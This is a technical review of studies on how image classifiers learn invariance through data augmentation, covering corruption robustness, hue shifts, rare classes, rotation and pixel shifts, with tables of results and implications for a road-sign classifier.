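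The minimum is the better choice because a few relevant training examples can greatly improve robustness. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. They also tested AugMix, a scheme that chains and blends common image alterations. Training on about 1,000 random AugMix transformations matched the full scheme, which normally supplies 5 million. Using about 100 of the transformations closest to the test corruptions did slightly better than the full scheme, while using the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around five points.

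To check the measure, they trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, the ranking of schemes by distance matched the ranking by error fairly well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation reached 0.90 for impulse noise. Some of the links are not obvious from the names. For example, sideways shifts helped with motion blur because AugMix lays shifted copies of an image over each other, which makes the result look blurred.

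But the correlation was only 0.27 for brightness, compared with 0.66 for contrast and 0.68 for fog. The measure is therefore weak on one of the changes that matter most for outdoor cameras. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features represent brightness badly because it varies so much between images.

### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

The distance measure also suggests that a method can do well on ImageNet-C because its training images happen to resemble that benchmark. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets (58.1% and 57.7%). The table gives each method's reduction in error, in percentage points.

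| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylised images (repainted in random styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its gain, and the narrowest, Patch Gaussian, lost nearly all of it. Methods that combine many different alterations kept more, probably because a varied set is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Other teams trained the adversarial noise and DeepAugment networks with different settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

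The 3.8-point improvement for adversarial noise also comes from very few corruptions. Error fell by 33 points on blue noise and 15 points on single-frequency noise. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and may have passed their filter by mistake. Error rose on six of the ten corruptions, though by less than a point on two of them.

### How far the papers disagree

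Most of the disagreement between Geirhos et al. and Rusak et al. comes from differences in how they trained and tested their networks. Both found that protection against other distortions is uneven, and Rusak et al. report an average over a benchmark that includes several corruptions noise training helps with.

Two studies directly conflict on whether training on one kind of pixel noise protects against another. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no protection. Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. The studies also prepared images differently, with Geirhos and colleagues converting each image to greyscale and cutting its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained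 network and kept half of each batch clean, and their results were worse when they trained from scratch.

Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Noise strength is the likely explanation, but this is unconfirmed because neither paper tried the other's training recipe on its own test. Either way, a model that handles moderate noise may still fail on severe noise of a slightly different type.

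### Hue and saturation

Lengyel and colleagues trained ordinary networks on eight image collections, with and without colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of each training image. They then shifted the hue of the test images by amounts covering the full circle and averaged the accuracy. The table shows the results for three of the collections, together with those for a network that has hue shifts of 120 degrees built into its layers.

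| Training | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | Cars, original | Cars, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jitter | 66.79% | 13.41% | 76.54% | 55.59% | 69.71% | 54.72% |
| Colour jitter | 68.75% | 68.44% | 80.59% | 80.65% | 69.37% | 67.10% |
| AugMix | 75.49% | 15.99% | 82.32% | 68.69% | not tested | not tested |
| Built-in hue shifts, no jitter | 68.18% | 33.33% | 76.22% | 67.16% | 66.85% | 56.90% |

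Colour jitter removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. AugMix gave the best accuracy on the original flowers but very low accuracy when their hue changed, even though some of its alterations affect colour. The network with built-in hue shifts was only partly protected, and on the flowers its accuracy peaked at -120, 0 and 120 degrees, the shifts built into its layers.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) also found that other kinds of training did not protect networks against hue rotation. Networks trained on noise or stylised images were about as fragile as the baseline, and adversarial training led to the largest drop in performance. Training on stylised images made the network rely more on shape, but evidently did not stop it from relying on colour.

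These results concern changes of another kind, and there is little evidence on colour shifts just past the edge of a jitter range. Lengyel and colleagues average over the whole hue circle, so their results don't separate shifts inside the jitter range from shifts outside it. The closest evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which ordinary networks needed stronger jitter than networks with built-in hue shifts to become equally robust. They would not have needed it if weak jitter had taught them to ignore hue in general. None of these papers reports training on a limited range of saturation or brightness and measuring accuracy step by step beyond it, as the digit-size experiments did for size.

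As with the blood vessels, variety in the original images can widen the range of changes a network handles. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested networks on photographs of house numbers with inverted colours. Networks trained in the ordinary way did well, and better than those trained with a special method for producing colour changes, because the original photographs already had many colours.

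Wide hue jitter hurts performance when a task depends on colour. In one test by Lengyel and colleagues, networks had to name a digit and say which of three colours it was. Networks designed to ignore colour scored only 24% and 29%, and colour jitter made the task unworkable. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) raises the same problem for lighting augmentation in robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Its proposed training method searches for the most harmful combination of saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but leaves hue unchanged. A road-sign classifier needs a similar limit on hue changes, since on European roads a red ring usually forbids an action and a blue disc usually requires one.

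## Does invariance learned on some classes carry over to others?

Invariance learned on some classes carries over partly to others, and least to classes with few training images. Networks do better when the classes shown under only some transformations closely resemble those shown under all of them, or when training shows every class under most of the relevant transformations. This matters for rare road signs and for signs that authorities introduce after a system is in use.

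### Classes with few images

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts in 49 classes. They made one version by rotating each image by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, a second by replacing the black background with a random dark shade, and a third by thickening or thinning the strokes (dilation or erosion).

They then removed images so that the size of the k-th largest class was proportional to 1/k², with a minimum of five images. This left 7,864 training images, with 4,828 in the largest class and about twenty classes at or near the minimum. Some characters may be harder than others, so they repeated the experiment with 30 random orderings of the classes from largest to smallest.

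Unlike ordinary augmentation, this procedure transformed each training image once and then left it fixed. In the rotation experiment, the network was therefore trained on only five angles for a class with five images, however long training lasted.

To measure invariance, they applied new random transformations to test images and computed the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence for each class. Smaller classes had higher divergence, for all three transformations and for two kinds of convolutional network. The networks were much less invariant on rare characters than on common ones, even though the transformations worked the same way on every class.

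A common remedy for rare classes is to show their images more often. Zhou and colleagues tried this, sampling all classes equally during the last 20 of 50 passes through the data. Divergence fell for classes of a given size, but it still depended heavily on size. Resampling only repeats existing images, so a class with five rotated images still gives the network only five angles.

A rare class has fewer original images as well as fewer transformations, and either could cause the problem. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues gave every class five original images and built the larger classes by applying more random transformations to them. In a class of 500, for example, each original would appear in about 100 versions. Divergence again rose as classes got smaller, so a lack of transformations is enough to cause the problem. This control is also similar to running augmentation code on some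 classes and skipping others, except that even the smallest classes here had a few random transformations.

### Augmenting every class

Zhou and colleagues use full augmentation as their ideal comparison, the "oracle". It applies the true transformation afresh to images of every class throughout training. Their main result is therefore about variation that only some classes received in quantity, and it isn't evidence against augmenting all classes alike.

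For variation that code cannot easily produce, Zhou and colleagues propose a method that learns it from the data, called generative invariance transfer.

1. Train an image generator on the whole dataset without class labels. It takes an image and produces altered versions, such as the same sign in different light. The input already shows what the object is, so the generator only has to learn how images vary, and it can learn much of this from the common classes.
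2. Train the classifier, sampling all classes equally in the later part of training, and pass up to about half of each batch through the generator. The labels stay the same.
3. Use the generator only for classes below a certain size, such as 25 images for road signs or 500 for CIFAR-10. Its images are worse than real ones and can lower accuracy on classes that already have plenty.

On the Kuzushiji-49 versions with altered backgrounds and strokes, the generator lowered divergence most for the smallest classes. The table shows its effect on accuracy, with every class weighted equally. All three columns use class-balanced resampling and a standard loss function. The last three datasets also had very uneven class sizes.

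| Dataset | Resampling only | With generator | With full augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-49, background | 42.21% | 49.99% | 44.22% |
| Kuzushiji-49, strokes | 39.48% | 49.18% | 53.55% |
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 64.45% | 75.19% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.28% | 77.25% | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.97% | 42.73% | not tested |

The generator beat full augmentation on backgrounds, possibly because it also learned natural variation in the handwriting, as Zhou and colleagues suggest.

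The most relevant result is on GTSRB, a dataset of photographs of 43 classes of German road signs. In this version, the largest class had 1,907 images and the smallest had five. The generator's gain of 10.7 percentage points looks large partly because it is measured against resampling, which did worse than ordinary training (68.88%). With a loss function designed for uneven classes, the generator raised accuracy from 77.25% to 81.39%, a smaller but still useful gain.

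The method didn't help on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RandAugment, a ready-made scheme of random image alterations, did better than the generator when both used the standard loss. Zhou and colleagues didn't try the generator on rotation because they knew of no similar model that had learned to rotate images.

On road signs, the generator varied the sign's colour as well as the lighting and background, which carries the same risk as wide hue jitter. Zhou and colleagues found that using the generator on all sign classes, instead of only the rare ones, lowered accuracy with the standard loss from 75.19% to 66.22%. They suspect that the generator is more likely to corrupt labels when the classes are finely divided.

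### One missing pose

The rare classes in Zhou and colleagues' experiments lacked most transformations. Perin and Deny (2024) withheld much less in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They made eight copies of each MNIST image, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, and removed the upright copies of one digit, such as 5, from the training set. The training set still included 5 at the other seven angles and every other digit at all eight, which is 79 of the 80 combinations of digit and angle.

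They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class, for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. All three did about as well on ordinary test images as on their training images, but far worse on the withheld upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, although some networks trained on other tasks improve suddenly long after they have fitted their training data.

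Training on nine digits at every angle was therefore not enough to teach the networks to recognise an upright 5. The design may have made this harder than the lack of upright 5s alone would have, because every upright training image showed another digit. The same could happen with a rare road sign that appears only upright in the training set. Every tilted sign in the set would then belong to another class, which could lead the network to mistake a tilted example of the rare sign for one of those classes.

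Accuracy on the withheld pose rose gradually as Perin and Deny added more angles, and it became high once there were enough. With eight angles, the nearest training pose is 45 degrees away, while with 36 it would be 10 degrees away. No network suddenly started treating all angles alike. Perin and Deny conclude that the networks rely on nearby examples and have no mechanism for learning rotation as a general rule, and they support this with a mathematical theory of very wide networks.

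Perin and Deny acknowledge that other datasets, deeper networks or different ways of initializing the weights might give better results. They also list augmentation as a possible remedy when the transformation is known. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) cites their result as a difficulty for learning symmetry through augmentation, but this applies only when augmentation leaves some classes incomplete.

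### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

In Perin and Deny's experiment, only one class was incomplete. Madan, Henry and colleagues studied the more common situation, in which every class lacks some views, in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020). For example, every training image of one car, a Ford Thunderbird, might show its front, while every image of another, a Mitsubishi Lancer, shows its side. The test would then be to recognise the Thunderbird from the side.

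They arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset consisted of 15,000 realistic computer-generated images of five car models from five ranges of viewing angle, which gives 25 combinations. They withheld five combinations, one in each row and column, and trained networks on varying numbers of the other 20. They kept the total number of training images the same, so covering more combinations meant fewer images of each. They also used photographs of toy vehicles, and images of digits shown in nine positions or at nine sizes.

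As training covered more of the grid, accuracy improved substantially on the withheld combinations and fell somewhat on new images of the trained ones. Madan and colleagues checked that the improvement didn't come from training viewpoints being closer to the withheld ones. Their results combine accuracy at naming the object with accuracy at naming the viewpoint, and the two did not consistently rise when measured separately. The combined figures therefore overstate the evidence that object recognition itself became less dependent on viewpoint.

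In the same study, a single network that named both object and viewpoint did as well as two separate networks, or slightly better, on trained combinations, but much worse on withheld ones. A plausible reason is that naming the object requires ignoring the viewpoint, while naming the viewpoint requires keeping it.

To examine this, Madan and colleagues scored individual neurons for selectivity to one category and invariance to viewpoint:

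$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category, $\bar a$ is its average activity for the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activity across viewpoints of the preferred category. Activity ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a neuron averages 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars. Then $S$ is 0.6. If its activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, $I$ is 0.8 and $\Gamma$ is about 0.69. If it ranges from 0.3 to 1, $I$ falls to 0.3 and $\Gamma$ to about 0.42.

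These scores rose as training covered more combinations, and they were higher in the separate networks. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove that such neurons cause the better accuracy.

### Carrying over between similar objects

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) gives the best evidence that invariance can carry over. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell apart 50 computer models of airplanes, each its own class. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the airplanes in every orientation, and the others turned fully about one axis but only slightly about the other two. Each airplane had about 4,000 images, whatever the split.

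Accuracy on the partly varied airplanes in unfamiliar orientations improved as the number of fully varied airplanes increased, but only for orientations that look like a familiar view rotated in the image plane. The pattern was the same in convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

They measured how close an orientation $\theta$ comes to such a turn. A single rotation about some axis can carry an object from any orientation to any other. If $\hat e_{\theta,\theta_s}$ is the axis that links $\theta$ to a familiar orientation $\theta_s$, and $c$ is the direction in which the camera points, the measure is

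$$E(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s} \big| c^\top \hat e_{\theta,\theta_s} \big|$$

It equals 1 when the object only rotates in the image plane. It equals 0 when the rotation axis is perpendicular to the line of sight for every familiar orientation, so that the rotation exposes a different side of the object.

This is encouraging for the road-sign requirement, because camera roll turns the sign within the picture. It conflicts with the poor results on rotated characters and digits, but the experiments differ. Zhou and colleagues' rarest classes had five images each, while each airplane had thousands. Perin and Deny used only eight separate angles in their main test and nine complete classes. The airplanes also resemble each other more than handwritten characters do, and each airplane class contained only one object. None of the three papers isolates which difference matters.

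Invariance probably carries over better between similar classes. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested large networks that already had extensive training on other images. They used computer models of objects from 54 categories and varied the objects' pose, position, size, lighting colour and background. When only some classes varied in training, the benefit carried over to very similar classes, but it was weaker for classes that differed even a little and much weaker for very different ones. This fits the airplane results and Cooper and colleagues' hypothesis that the effect comes from neurons that respond to features shared by familiar and unfamiliar objects.

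By this reasoning, a new speed-limit sign would benefit from the other speed-limit signs in the training set, but a sign with an unusual shape and symbol probably would not benefit much.

### Uneven variation in ordinary photographs

The researchers in these experiments chose which classes would vary, but in ordinary photographs some classes already vary more than others. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, studied networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the distance $d$ that an alteration moved a network's internal representation of an image, and the typical distance $b$ between the representations of two different images. Their invariance score is $(b-d)/b$, which is 1 if the alteration leaves the representation unchanged and 0 if it moves the representation as far as an unrelated image's would typically be.

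Most of the invariance came from the photographs themselves. The usual augmentation, random crops and left-right flips, added a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to changes in size. Training made the networks less invariant to rotation, which this augmentation doesn't include.

They then looked for the alterations that best explain how photographs within a class differ. For each alteration, they checked whether applying it to one photograph made the network's description of it more similar to that of another photograph of the same class. No single alteration did this across all classes, and the best raised similarity by only 0.02%. When they chose the best alteration for each class separately, the average gain was 3.36%. Some of this difference is inevitable, because choosing separately for each class can't do worse than making one choice for all. But similar classes also tended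 to share the same best alterations, which chance alone wouldn't explain. For velvet and wool, the best alteration was rotation, as one would expect of fabrics with no natural upright position.

A large photograph collection can contain many partly varied classes without anyone intending it. For example, it might show velvet at every angle but almost never show a bus on its side.

Augmenting all classes alike would even this out, but it can lower accuracy on some of them. Random crops raised overall accuracy from 63.49% to 70.05%, yet about 12% of classes did worse with them, some by as much as 22 percentage points. Turning off an augmentation for the classes it harms could improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, but those classes would then miss the variation that the others receive.

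### Rare signs and new signs

These results suggest checking how many transformations each class has been trained with, as well as how many images. Camera roll is easy to cover, because code can rotate every sign. For arrow signs, a team can narrow the range of rotations instead of switching rotation off. Weather and backgrounds are harder to vary, so a team may need more photographs of the rare signs, or a generator whose output someone checks.

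A team also has to test each class separately, because an average over all images can hide failures on rare signs. Suppose a 10-degree roll changes the prediction for 1% of common-sign images and 30% of rare-sign images, and rare signs make up 1% of the test set. The overall flip rate is then only about 1.3%. The requirement covers "any road sign", so the team should report the flip rate for each class. That requires enough test images of every rare sign, since five photographs are too few to measure a flip rate of 5%.

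Classes added after training raise the same problem. Suppose a government introduces a sign for electric scooters, and a team updates its classifier with twenty upright photographs. None of these experiments added a class to a finished classifier, but the closest ones give little reason to expect that invariance to tilt will carry over fully from the old signs to the new one. The team should augment the new class in the same way as the others and measure its flip rate separately before release.

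Training networks to compare transformed versions of the same image may reduce this problem. Perin and Deny write that such networks can extend transformations such as three-dimensional rotations to new classes "somewhat", so the team would still need to test each new sign.

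## Does it hold for unfamiliar images, even in large models?

Learned invariance often weakens on images that look different from the training images, even when training covered the transformation. Very large models do much better on unusual images, but published tests rarely show whether those models had trained on similar ones.

In the road-sign example, the camera might roll by 7 degrees, well inside the sampled range, while a common sign is far away and half hidden by a branch.

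### A one-pixel change

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks pretrained on ImageNet from the software packages Keras and PyTorch. Such networks are trained on random crops, so a photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel are equally likely to appear in training. For each network, they took 1,000 test photographs, used four methods to make pairs of versions that differed by a single pixel, and recorded the flip rate.

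1. Cut a random square out of the photograph, as training does, resize it to the network's input size, and shift the square by one pixel diagonally.
2. Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and move it by one pixel.
3. Do the same, but fill the black area with averages of nearby pixels.
4. Leave the shrunken photograph where it is and change its size by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

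People cannot see the difference within any of these pairs, yet the flip rate was close to 30% in the worst cases. The table gives the results for five of the networks.

| Network | Random crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

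The 30% figure therefore applies to shrunken photographs on an artificial background, which these networks had not trained on. For crops like those in training, the flip rate was between 5% and 14%. Even at 6%, a shift too small to see changes the label of about one photograph in sixteen. Unlike the figures from Engstrom and colleagues, these are not worst-case rates, because nobody searched for a harmful shift.

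When the photograph was shrunk to around 220 pixels, close to the size that most of the networks expect, a one-pixel change flipped about 10% of predictions. At around 100 pixels, it flipped about 30% for the more modern networks. This matches the result for the CIFAR-10 networks, which were stable mainly on images made the same way as their training images.

### Typical and unusual photographs

Photographs can also be unfamiliar in how they frame their subject. Azulay and Weiss marked the position of the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were centred close-ups of the dog's face. Other categories showed similar biases in position and size. A network can fit such photographs even if it ignores small shifts only in centred close-ups.

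They then tested directly whether unfamiliar photographs are less stable. To measure how typical each test photograph was, they represented it by its activations in ResNet-50's last hidden layer and averaged the correlation of these activations with those of the ten most similar training photographs. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while the same dog at a distance, among other objects, scores low.

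They shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel, using the same cropping method as in training. The flip rate was near zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical. All three networks in this test showed nearly the same pattern, which makes sense because they had trained on the same photographs.

This invariance is partial because it depends on how familiar the photograph is. Azulay and Weiss compare the networks to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares each new input with stored training examples. Adding shifted copies of the examples teaches it to handle shifts of those examples, but not of very different images.

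Labels may flip more often on unusual photographs partly because those photographs are harder to classify. If a network gives "dog" 35% and "wolf" 34%, almost any disturbance will flip the label. But near-ties don't seem to explain the whole effect, because the average change in the top class's probability also rose as photographs became less typical. One network's confidence also predicted how often other networks flipped, but typicality predicted it better. The cause hardly matters for the road-sign requirement, since any changed label is a failure.

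Blurring each layer's values before subsampling, a known remedy for sensitivity to shifts, only partly solved the problem on ImageNet. Networks with this blur still changed their predictions for about 15% of shrunken photographs and up to 20% of the least typical crops.

Blurring doesn't guarantee that a network's output stays the same when the image shifts. Suppose a layer produces the values (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the image then moves by one pixel, which moves the 1 one place to the left. Blurring and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) for the original and (1, 6, 1, 0) for the shifted version. Both add up to 8, so a network that sums them gets the same total. But networks usually set low values to zero before summing. If the cutoff is 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Whether the totals differ depends on the network's learned weights.

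### The right answer for different reasons

A network can also be accurate at every trained angle without processing them all the same way. On digits rotated by quarter turns, augmented networks were nearly as accurate as networks with built-in invariance, so Moskalev and colleagues checked which parts of the digit the networks relied on.

They did this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Let $m(x)$ be the map for a digit and $m(gx)$ the map for its rotated copy. Turning the second map back with $g^{-1}$ lines the two up, and their similarity is

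$$\frac{m(x)\cdot g^{-1}m(gx)}{\|m(x)\|\;\|g^{-1}m(gx)\|}$$

averaged over digits and rotations. It equals 1 if the network relies on the same strokes at every angle. A network that recognised an upright 7 by its top bar and a sideways 7 by the end of its stem would score low, even if it always answered "7".

| Network | Rotation: accuracy | Rotation: saliency similarity | Shift: accuracy | Shift: saliency similarity |
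|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the augmented networks learned a separate set of features for each rotation. In the last hidden layer, the representations of rotated copies of the same digit were often far apart, though still within the region for the correct class.

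The score of 0.17 may exaggerate the difference, because the maps keep only the few most important pixels, and a slight change in ranking can replace some of them. But Kvinge and colleagues reported a compatible result in convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits. The intermediate layers did not become more equivariant during training, and the invariance seemed to come from the final layers.

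Separate features for each angle would be harmless if they worked on every image. To test whether they do, Moskalev and colleagues gradually changed the test images from digits to pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset in the same format. They used the same quarter-turn rotations as in training. The augmented networks' invariance worsened quickly, even after a slight change in the images, while networks with built-in invariance stayed stable.

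The networks were five-layer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit in the first layer and have no built-in invariance, even to shifts. Photographs and convolutional networks could give different results. Clothing is also a severe test for a digit classifier, because no digit label is correct for it. The early decline is more informative because it occurred while the images still looked mostly like digits.

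### The cost of penalising variation

The third row of the table shows an attempt to repair this. Moskalev and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss $L$ whenever the raw scores for a digit and its rotated copy differed:

$$L + \nu \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x)-f(gx)\|^2$$

They raised $\nu$, which sets the strength of the penalty, until the saliency similarity reached at least 0.95. This reduced the logit error for rotation from 98.6 to 0.02, and the invariance held as the images changed to clothing. But accuracy dropped by 6.1 percentage points for rotation and 3.1 for shifts.

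A simple linear network, $f(x) = Wx$, suggests why. Write $\varepsilon = x - gx$ for the difference between a digit and its rotated copy. The penalty is then proportional to $\|W\varepsilon\|^2$, and reducing it in very small steps over a time $t$ gives

$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top t}$$

The network's response to $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, while its response to changes perpendicular to $\varepsilon$ stays the same. The penalty can therefore reduce the network's sensitivity but never increase it.

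For a single image, this argument shows a loss of sensitivity in only one direction. The evidence for a broader loss comes from experiments with the perceptrons, where the penalty made the output much less responsive to input changes in general. A less responsive network has more trouble telling a 3 from an 8, and Moskalev and colleagues suggest this general loss of sensitivity as the reason for the lost accuracy. They compare it to the effect of very strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small.

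### How much invariance survives

Kvinge and colleagues found a milder effect. They trained ten convolutional networks on the digits 0 to 8 with random rotations and ten with rotation built in. All twenty exceeded 98% accuracy. They then tested how invariant the networks were to rotations in 45-degree steps on other images, ranging from corrupted versions of familiar pictures to images of a completely different kind.

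They measured invariance in the last hidden layer by taking the average distance between its representations of rotated copies of an image and the mean of those representations, then dividing by the typical distance between different images. On unfamiliar images, the augmented networks were far more invariant than networks with random weights. The networks with built-in rotation were even more invariant, but that gap was small compared with the gap between trained and untrained networks.

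In the final class probabilities, the untrained networks again looked the most invariant, probably because they respond little to any change in the image. The same could happen to a trained network on very strange images. If a digit classifier gives every picture of a coat nearly the same output, rotating the coat won't change the output much either. The hidden-layer measure corrects for this by dividing by the typical distance between different images, but the class-probability measure does not. Kvinge and colleagues therefore describe the learned invariance as extending "mildly" and treat apparent invariance on very different images as possible insensitivity.

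These findings are compatible with the fast decline in the perceptrons. Kvinge and colleagues emphasise that trained networks are more invariant than untrained ones, while Moskalev and colleagues emphasise that they still fall short of built-in invariance. Both teams consider built-in invariance more reliable when the inputs may change.

### Invariance on new tasks

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task for another, often by keeping its weights and training only a new final layer. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, measured how much learned invariance transfers. They pasted cut-out photographs of objects, such as a banana or a sock, onto nature scenes. They trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, blur and hue changes, and tested each network on other kinds of image.

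Their score is the distance between a network's descriptions of two transformed versions of the same image, divided by the typical distance between any two images. Lower scores mean more invariance. The last column covers networks trained without transformations.

| Test images | Trained on this transformation | Trained on another one | Trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
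| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Invariance carried over almost fully to new objects. This is better than Zhou and colleagues found for rare classes, but here every training object had the full range of variation, and the new objects had the same backgrounds and cut-out style as the training objects.

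Training on the right transformation improved the score by 0.25 on the training objects but by only 0.07 on photographs from CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on those from CIFAR-100. The scores averaged for each CIFAR dataset varied by about 0.2. Speicher and colleagues describe the overall result as a medium to high degree of invariance under distribution shift, which seems generous for the real photographs.

Even partial invariance can be useful on a new task. In another experiment, they trained networks on 30 objects and then trained a new final layer for 30 different ones. Networks did much better when both tasks had the same transformations, and on the cut-out objects this match mattered more than the choice of network or an increase from 1,000 to 500,000 training images. On CIFAR photographs, the number of training images mattered as much or more. Accuracy fell quickly if the first task lacked a transformation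 that the new task required, while extra transformations did no harm as long as the new task didn't depend on what they changed.

Invariance hurts performance when the new task depends on what the network learned to ignore. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs while ignoring the objects. When they fixed its weights and trained a new final layer to name the pasted objects, it was right only 15% of the time, compared with 56% for a network trained on the plain photographs. A road-sign network trained to ignore stickers might be equally hard to reuse for finding vandalised signs.

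Pretraining on ImageNet doesn't automatically help with rotation either. Kvinge and colleagues trained four network designs on overhead pictures of ships, which can point in any direction. Networks that started from ImageNet weights ended up with less rotation-invariant hidden layers than those trained from scratch, although the results for the final output were mixed. ImageNet contains very few upside-down objects, so there was little rotation invariance to carry over.

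### Larger image networks and unusual poses

Much larger training sets might leave fewer images unfamiliar. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) tested 38 image networks, the largest trained on billions of photographs. They rendered 17 three-dimensional object models against various backgrounds and rotated each about one of three axes. Accuracy was 14.5% to 45.5% lower (29.5% on average) for poses more than 10 degrees from upright than for those within 10 degrees.

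Networks trained on more images generally did better. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. A smaller network trained the same way on the same images did only about as well as many networks trained on far fewer, so network size mattered too. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, was also among the best but did not beat EfficientNet-L2.

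Noisy Student was trained with random rotations and shears of the whole image, while SWAG was trained with only crops and flips. Noisy Student was especially stable when the whole image rotated, but less so when only the object rotated against an upright background or turned to show another side. The two models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

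When a camera rolls, the whole image rotates, including the road sign and the street behind it, and rotation augmentation covers this case. A sign hanging loose from one bolt rotates against an upright street, which is harder for most of the best networks. Abbas and Deny found that weaker networks, by contrast, did better with the background upright, apparently because they relied on it to recognise the object.

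Accuracy fell further when changes were combined. When objects rotated about all three axes and also changed size, it dropped by between 24.5% and 78.2%, and the best network was right 75% of the time. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for the separate changes predicted accuracy on the combination well. For example, a network that was right on 90% of resized objects and 80% of rotated ones would be right on about 72% of objects with both changes.

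The rendered poses were more extreme than everyday ones. On photographs people took while walking around real objects, performance dropped by an average of only 5.2% compared with a set of ordinary photographs, and four networks trained on very large datasets performed almost equally well on both sets.

### People and vision-language models

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also tested people and vision-language models, which take both images and text. The test showed 51 rendered objects without a background, upright and in unusual poses, and offered two names for each, so guessing would score 50%.

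| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The image networks did poorly on unusual poses, even SWAG, which scored 70.1%. Gemini did nearly as well as people given unlimited time. Models from other companies varied widely, and Claude 3 Opus, which is older than the Claude model in the table, scored 45.8%, slightly below chance.

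The choice of images was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues used Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 to select the poses, and it had misclassified 45 of the 96 unusual poses. The wrong name offered as a choice was usually that network's own wrong answer. On the poses that it had classified correctly, the five image networks averaged 80.0%, still well below people's near-perfect score. On the poses that it had misclassified, they averaged 54.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did only 2.7% worse than on the correctly classified ones.

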